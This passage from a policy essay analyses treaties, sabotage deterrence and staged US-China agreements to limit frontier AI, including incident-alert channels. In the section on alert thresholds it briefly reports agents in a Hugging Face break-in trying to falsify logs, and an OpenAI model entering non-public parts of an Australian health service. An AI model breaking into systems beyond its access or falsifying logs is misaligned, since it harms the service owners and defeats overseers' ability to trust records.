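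Scher and colleagues would make withdrawal much less attractive. Their proposed agreement has no end date. A country could leave if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face force if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for such far-reaching obligations on a country that leaves.

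These rules might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres to comply with a treaty it was leaving. China would be just as unlikely to hand over its chip factories.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The short period is meant to free members to respond if an outsider suddenly gets enough chips to catch up, before it finishes building. But four months, which is at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, would also give the remaining members less time to prepare for a former partner's return to the race. Whatever the length, the treaty should restart the full notice period if a country suspends its withdrawal, so that no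 country can repeat North Korea's one-day exit.

### Protective actions and the use of force

If other measures fail, the MIRI draft allows "protective actions" against both members and non-members. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and the bombing of data centres. A country could act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or about to start. It would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans and the Security Council first, but could skip them in an emergency.

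The draft also sets limits on such attacks. The attacker would have to minimise harm to civilians, publish its reasons and targets as soon as security allowed, and say what would make it stop attacking. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council could penalise the attacker if the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. These restrictions are sensible, but a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked might retaliate despite such a promise.

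MIRI argues that some governments or companies may want the wealth and power of superintelligence too much for any threat to deter them, so a coalition must be able to stop them physically. The possibility of such actors is a serious reason to plan for force, but it also makes the coalition more likely to have to use force.

Syria shows that a threat of force can work without being carried out. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's patron, helped negotiate a way out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and within a year it had shipped out its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. But it had kept some weapons, and its forces used sarin again in April 2017. American missile strikes that month and allied strikes in 2018 did not make it disclose the rest. Russia, whose cooperation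 had made the 2013 threat effective, now made further penalties much weaker by protecting Syria. It vetoed the renewal of the UN inquiry that had identified those responsible.

In Iran, military force badly damaged both the nuclear plants and the inspections. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA board's finding, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), the bombing prevented an inspection of an enrichment plant that Iran had just declared, which inspectors have still never seen.

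Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026) said that the IAEA and Western powers thought most of it had survived. The agency normally wants to check such material every month, but in February 2026 it could not say how much remained or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

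Further pressure has not restored access to the bombed sites. European powers brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, and Iran cancelled a new inspection arrangement two months later. American and Israeli forces attacked nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. In November 2026, Iran said it would admit inspectors to the damaged sites only once the war had permanently ended and its other conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had seen no sign that Iran was rebuilding the sites, so the attacks seem to have delayed enrichment. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still asking for access on 19 November, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

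An attack on a data centre could leave the same uncertainty. It would destroy chips, but copies of the weights are easier to hide than uranium, and the researchers would still know their methods. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people expect governments to sabotage one another's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no superpower would wait while a rival built an AI that could dominate it. The threatened superpower would first try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres or broader hostilities. If each side expected this, neither would dare to bid for dominance.

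MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but MAIM relies on striking before the other side finishes its project. It also gives each government more discretion than the MIRI agreement, which would ban such projects for everyone and require the attacker to explain itself in public. But both ultimately depend on a government's willingness to destroy another country's computers.

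The first difficulty is knowing when to strike. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs that carry out AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this may be too late, because the final steps to superintelligence could be very quick. It also predicts that automation will increase so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. An earlier line would have to cover many general models, since a better programming model is usually also better at AI research.

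Hendrycks and Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that, under most projections, fully automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. This is a fair point about extreme attacks, but AI research is less clear-cut. AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, and it is hard to say how large the speed-up would have to be before Beijing ought to attack.

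The attacker also has to find the project and stop it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government could hide its data centres, spread training among several sites or rebuild after an attack. A cyberattack on a training run may only send developers back to their last saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games on superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. The games are limited evidence, but their results fit the history of Stuxnet.

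Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's best models need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in hot, conspicuous buildings that are hard to put underground. Protecting these buildings would take time and money away from research and warn rivals in advance, so deterrence could be useful even if it only slowed a project down. Their argument is reasonable for now, but it depends on data centres staying vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security would have to be good enough to keep models from terrorists, yet poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. If developers protected themselves against cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

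Escalation is the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might reasonably fear nuclear retaliation if it attacked American data centres. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also fears a standoff in which each government searches the other's research for signs that it must attack at once.

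Hendrycks and Khoja blame much of this danger on the race to superintelligence. They argue that governments would be tempted to attack anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings, smaller first steps and inspections. They may be right about the temptation, but MIRI points out a circular problem. Governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they would not know when to carry it out. A treaty with a compute limit would help because it gives both sides a clearer line and a way to check compliance.

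Mazarr would instead have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their societies more resilient to AI threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to protect the American AI industry so that it could survive an attack. This could reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also make a ban harder to enforce, because the same defences would protect a data centre whose owner broke the rules.

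### When the main penalty is resumption

Between the United States and China, sanctions work slowly, and force could be suicidal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that, without a way to shut down each other's chips, the two would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But each could also respond to a violation by resuming its own AI development. This would not require a Security Council vote, and the violator could no longer count on being the only one racing.

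The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already allows a country to suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party seriously breaches it. The convention requires three months' notice except in urgent cases, and an AI agreement would need to shorten that period.

MIRI itself warns that members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not sure they could stop a violator. The threat of this could deter a violation, but if a member carried it out, there would be two dangerous projects instead of one.

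A government that considers AI development catastrophic can still have reason to resume it after a rival cheats. In the earlier example with a large danger, a country gets −25 if its rival races alone and −15 if both race. Resuming is therefore the better choice, and the threat to resume is believable even though both governments dread a race. But this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it adds an amount E, resuming gives −15 − E, which is better than −25 only if E is below 10. If E were 12, for example, the country would do better to hold back, and a rival who understood this could cheat without fearing resumption.

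A limited response is easier to believe. If a treaty caps training at 10^25 operations and a violator completes a run of 4 × 10^25, the other side could gain the right to train up to 4 × 10^25, but no further. The naval powers did something similar in 1938, when Japan would not say whether it was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit in a treaty it had refused to sign. The United States, Britain and France used an escape clause to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons, which kept a limit in place and denied Japan part of the advantage it was seeking.

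Domestic pressure would also make the threat to resume work more believable. American companies would lobby hard to restart if China cheated, whatever the president thought of the danger. China might even worry that the United States would use a minor breach as an excuse to restart.

The threat to resume is also unequal, because the United States has far more chips and could resume on a much larger scale than China could. The American threat might deter China, but a Chinese threat would worry the United States less, so China would have reason to want additional penalties.

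Resuming AI development is therefore a plausible penalty for breaking a slowdown or a compute limit, because both sides would still be some way short of disaster after one matched the other's violation. It is a poor penalty for breaking a ban on superintelligence, because a government that expects any superintelligence to kill everyone gains nothing by building a second one. That government would have to stop the first by persuasion, sabotage or force.

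## Building an agreement in stages

These penalties matter only once there is an agreement. The United States and China have not agreed to any shared limit on frontier AI and have never inspected each other's data centres. They could begin with commitments that would do little harm if one side cheated, and add stricter ones as the early ones prove workable.

The earlier deterrence formula shows why small commitments need less trust. Suppose a government gains 1 by hiding an AI accident and loses 5 if its rival finds out. Hiding accidents stops being worthwhile if the rival discovers 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17 percent, of them. In the earlier example, where the gain was 10, the rival had to discover 67 percent.

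### What each stage has to prove

| Stage | What both sides do | What they should know before they go further |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Warn each other of serious AI accidents | Alerts arrive within hours and somebody answers |
| Shared testing methods | Run the same safety tests | Both get the same result from the same model |
| Declarations | List large data centres and their chips | The lists match satellite images and chip records |
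| Trial inspections | Admit inspectors to one or two sites | Inspectors can do their work without taking secrets home |
| Limits | Cap training, at a high level to begin with | A breach would come to light before it became decisive |

Shared testing could start with models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. American and Chinese institutes would each test both models, then compare scores. If they disagreed about what counts as a dangerous answer, they would find out before any agreement relied on the tests.

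Each side could check the other's declarations against what it already knows. Suppose China has 100 large data centres and leaves five off its list. If American intelligence agencies knew of a random 40 of the 100, there would be a 93 percent chance that they knew of at least one of the missing five. The real chance would be lower, because a government would leave out the sites it thought nobody had noticed.

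Trial inspections have a good precedent. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring their own instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules on verification.

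The early stages show whether procedures work, but they reveal little about a rival's intentions. A government that planned to cheat on limits later would still send honest accident reports now. Suppose an American official sees a 50 percent chance that China would keep a future limit. If a sincere government handles its reports properly 95 percent of the time and an insincere one 90 percent, good reports raise that estimate only to 51 percent. A chip inventory is more informative. If a sincere government would pass it 90 percent of the time and one hiding chips would pass 40 percent of the time, a pass raises the estimate to 69 percent.

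### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on the first stage in principle. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it.

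Bessent gave the fullest account of the American aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would begin the second stage. China's public summary mentioned only risks and benefits, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

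The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. China's foreign ministry said in September that it would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

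The next round was due in November, and the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had settled on the 27th. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) suggested in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December, there was no public report that the round had taken place or that either government had called it off.

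The link to trade makes the talks fragile. The two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and Washington accuses Beijing of breaking its promise to ease supplies of rare earths, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the truce collapsed, the AI channel might close too, at a time when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

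Military contacts offer a second route. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that work on a memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

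### The unwritten Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi's November understanding on military AI is hard to interpret because it exists only in Bessent's description. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* then quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different rules. A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the first, but probably not the other two.

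The Chinese account is vaguer still. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article did not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

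The leaders put other commitments in writing that day. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supports the understanding but told VOA that it lacks concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Working through a few such scenarios together would show whether both armies mean the same thing by human involvement.

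According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but he did not name any.

### What an alert channel needs

Governments can't report accidents they haven't heard about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. California's normal 15-day deadline would be far too long for an international alert. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until detectors in Sweden picked up the fallout. That September, states adopted a convention that requires governments to notify other countries immediately of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

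The two countries also need a common threshold for giving notice. Triolo suggests a notice whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July, nearly 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face and tried to falsify logs. That incident would clearly qualify under Triolo's rule but perhaps not under Chan's.

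A low threshold for reporting incidents could produce so many notices that recipients stop reading them carefully. If each country had 80 incidents a year, it would send a notice every four or five days. With a high threshold, years might pass before anyone learned whether the channel worked. Regular test messages would solve that problem, and operators already test the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour.

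An alert also has to be believable. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without common criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government could also mistake a deliberate intrusion for an accident if the attacker described it as one. A useful notice would therefore include the time, the affected systems and enough of the agent's logs for the other side to stop the agent.

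Finally, a communication channel only works if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes, who could deal with ordinary incidents without waiting for politicians. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants incidents involving nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

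Even a well-run channel between two countries would leave out victims in other countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. Australia would not have learned of this through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

### Whether the talks can lead further

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. At an event VOA reported on, he said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on the technology. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

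Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues for regular contact before an emergency. There is some historical support for this approach. Thirty-five states promised in Helsinki in 1975 to announce military manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed their missile treaty that December.

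For now, McGuire has the better evidence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip rules, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Helsinki process also needed a change of Soviet leadership before it produced real inspections. But McGuire is describing the present relationship, which an accident or a new president could change. A working channel would then save the two governments months of preparation.

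### Other places to start

Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China, South Korea and Australia, so a common duty to disclose incidents could cover many of the countries that a two-party channel leaves out. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU or as a guest. A larger obstacle is that, as Stan reported, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The compact therefore looks more promising as a set of principles and reporting rules than as a route to limits.

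Scientists from China and Western countries also proposed an agreement in stages in September 2024, after an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice. They wanted national safety authorities to agree first on a minimal set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). Later, the authorities could adopt methods to verify one another's rules. In July 2026, leading figures at AI companies appealed for tools to pace automated AI development. Their appeal is narrower, and the US government could act on it without negotiating with anyone.

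Scher and colleagues also include a staged version of the agreement they drafted for MIRI, which builds up from current conditions to the full halt. They admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. They warn that delay makes verification harder, because hardware spreads, chip production may become less concentrated and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

Slow progress through the stages would weaken the limit. Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the preliminary stages took three years at that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations would then be about as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. To keep the original effect, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22. A delay like the 12 years between Helsinki and the missile treaty would be far too long. Governments would do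 better to overlap the stages, for instance by testing inspection equipment while they are still arguing about the alert threshold.

### A limit that depends on the other side

A country could also write the stages into its own law. An American clause might work like this:

1. No developer may use more than 10^27 operations to train a model.
2. The limit falls to 10^26 once inspectors have confirmed, in two half-yearly reports in a row, that China has declared its large data centres and applies the same limit.
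3. If inspectors find a violation, the limit rises to the size of the violator's training run, but never above 10^27.

China would pass a matching law. Each country would know in advance what it gained from passing inspections and what would happen if it broke the limit.

China could exploit this clause by declaring most of its data centres and hiding one. It would pass inspection, the American limit would fall by a factor of ten, and training could continue at the hidden site. The law should therefore also require a chip inventory that leaves only a small number of chips unaccounted for. China might instead pass two inspections and then refuse further visits, so that inspectors could never find a violation. To prevent this, each confirmation should expire after six months, and refusing an inspection should have the same effect as a finding of a violation.

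American companies could exploit the clause as well. If the lower limit applied 60 days after the second report, and only to new training runs, a developer with 500,000 H100s could complete 10^27 operations in 58 days, before the limit took effect. The lower limit should therefore apply to runs already under way. Companies would also have a financial interest in accusing Chinese competitors, so their complaints should lead to an inspection rather than directly to a higher limit.

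The president may be the hardest player to constrain. A 2015 law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with its nuclear deal and that the deal served American security. Trump refused in October 2017, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance. Presidents made the opposite error with Pakistan. A 1985 law allowed American aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept certifying this while they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. They stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal.

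Congress could let the inspectors' report change the limit automatically, but American courts might object. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat a later decision by members of the Montreal Protocol as binding American law, partly because it had doubts about giving an international body such power. A safer clause would require an American official to act on the report within 30 days and justify any departure from it in court.

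Conditional laws can also cause a deadlock, with each country waiting for the other to go first. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable efforts, but it never adopted the higher target. It would help to set a common starting date and to separate the first inspections from any change in the limits.

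An unconditional limit, such as the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, avoids these tricks because it does not depend on a rival's behaviour. It is also better evidence of sincerity. But it uses up the country's lead and leaves it less to offer in a negotiation. It makes most sense for measures that a country wants for its own safety anyway, such as incident reporting or a short waiting period. Deeper cuts in training compute are better suited to a conditional clause, because they are worth much more if the rival makes them too.

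### Treaty, executive agreement or national law

| Form | What it takes in the United States | Speed | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | Six months for the 1987 missile treaty; the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, three years after signature | In practice, a president who gives notice |
| Executive agreement | The president's approval | Days, once negotiators have finished | The next president |
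| Parallel national laws | An act of Congress, and a separate law in the other country | Months or years | Either country's lawmakers; a president can also weaken enforcement |

The 2015 Iran deal was a political commitment, weaker than a formal executive agreement. Nobody signed it, and President Barack Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Before negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and began to restore sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that even if China passes American inspections, the United States might still abandon an agreement after its next election.

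A treaty would not completely solve this problem. President George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty on missile defence in 2002 with six months' notice, and Trump withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019. Congress can make withdrawal harder. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the support of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although no court has tested it. Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the SALT I limits on missiles in 1972. That is easier than winning two thirds of the Senate, and gives both parties some stake in the result.

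Without a treaty, countries can begin parallel restraint quickly and end it just as quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Laws would be harder to reverse than these pauses, at least in the United States, where opponents of a repeal can block it in the Senate. In China the Communist Party's leaders control the legislature, so a Chinese law would offer less assurance that the policy would last.

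The right legal form depends on the stage. An executive agreement is enough for incident notices and shared tests, since little is lost if a later president ends them. Declarations need a national law, because companies have to supply the information. For limits, the United States would need both a law that binds its companies and a congressionally approved agreement that gives inspectors the right to enter data centres in China.
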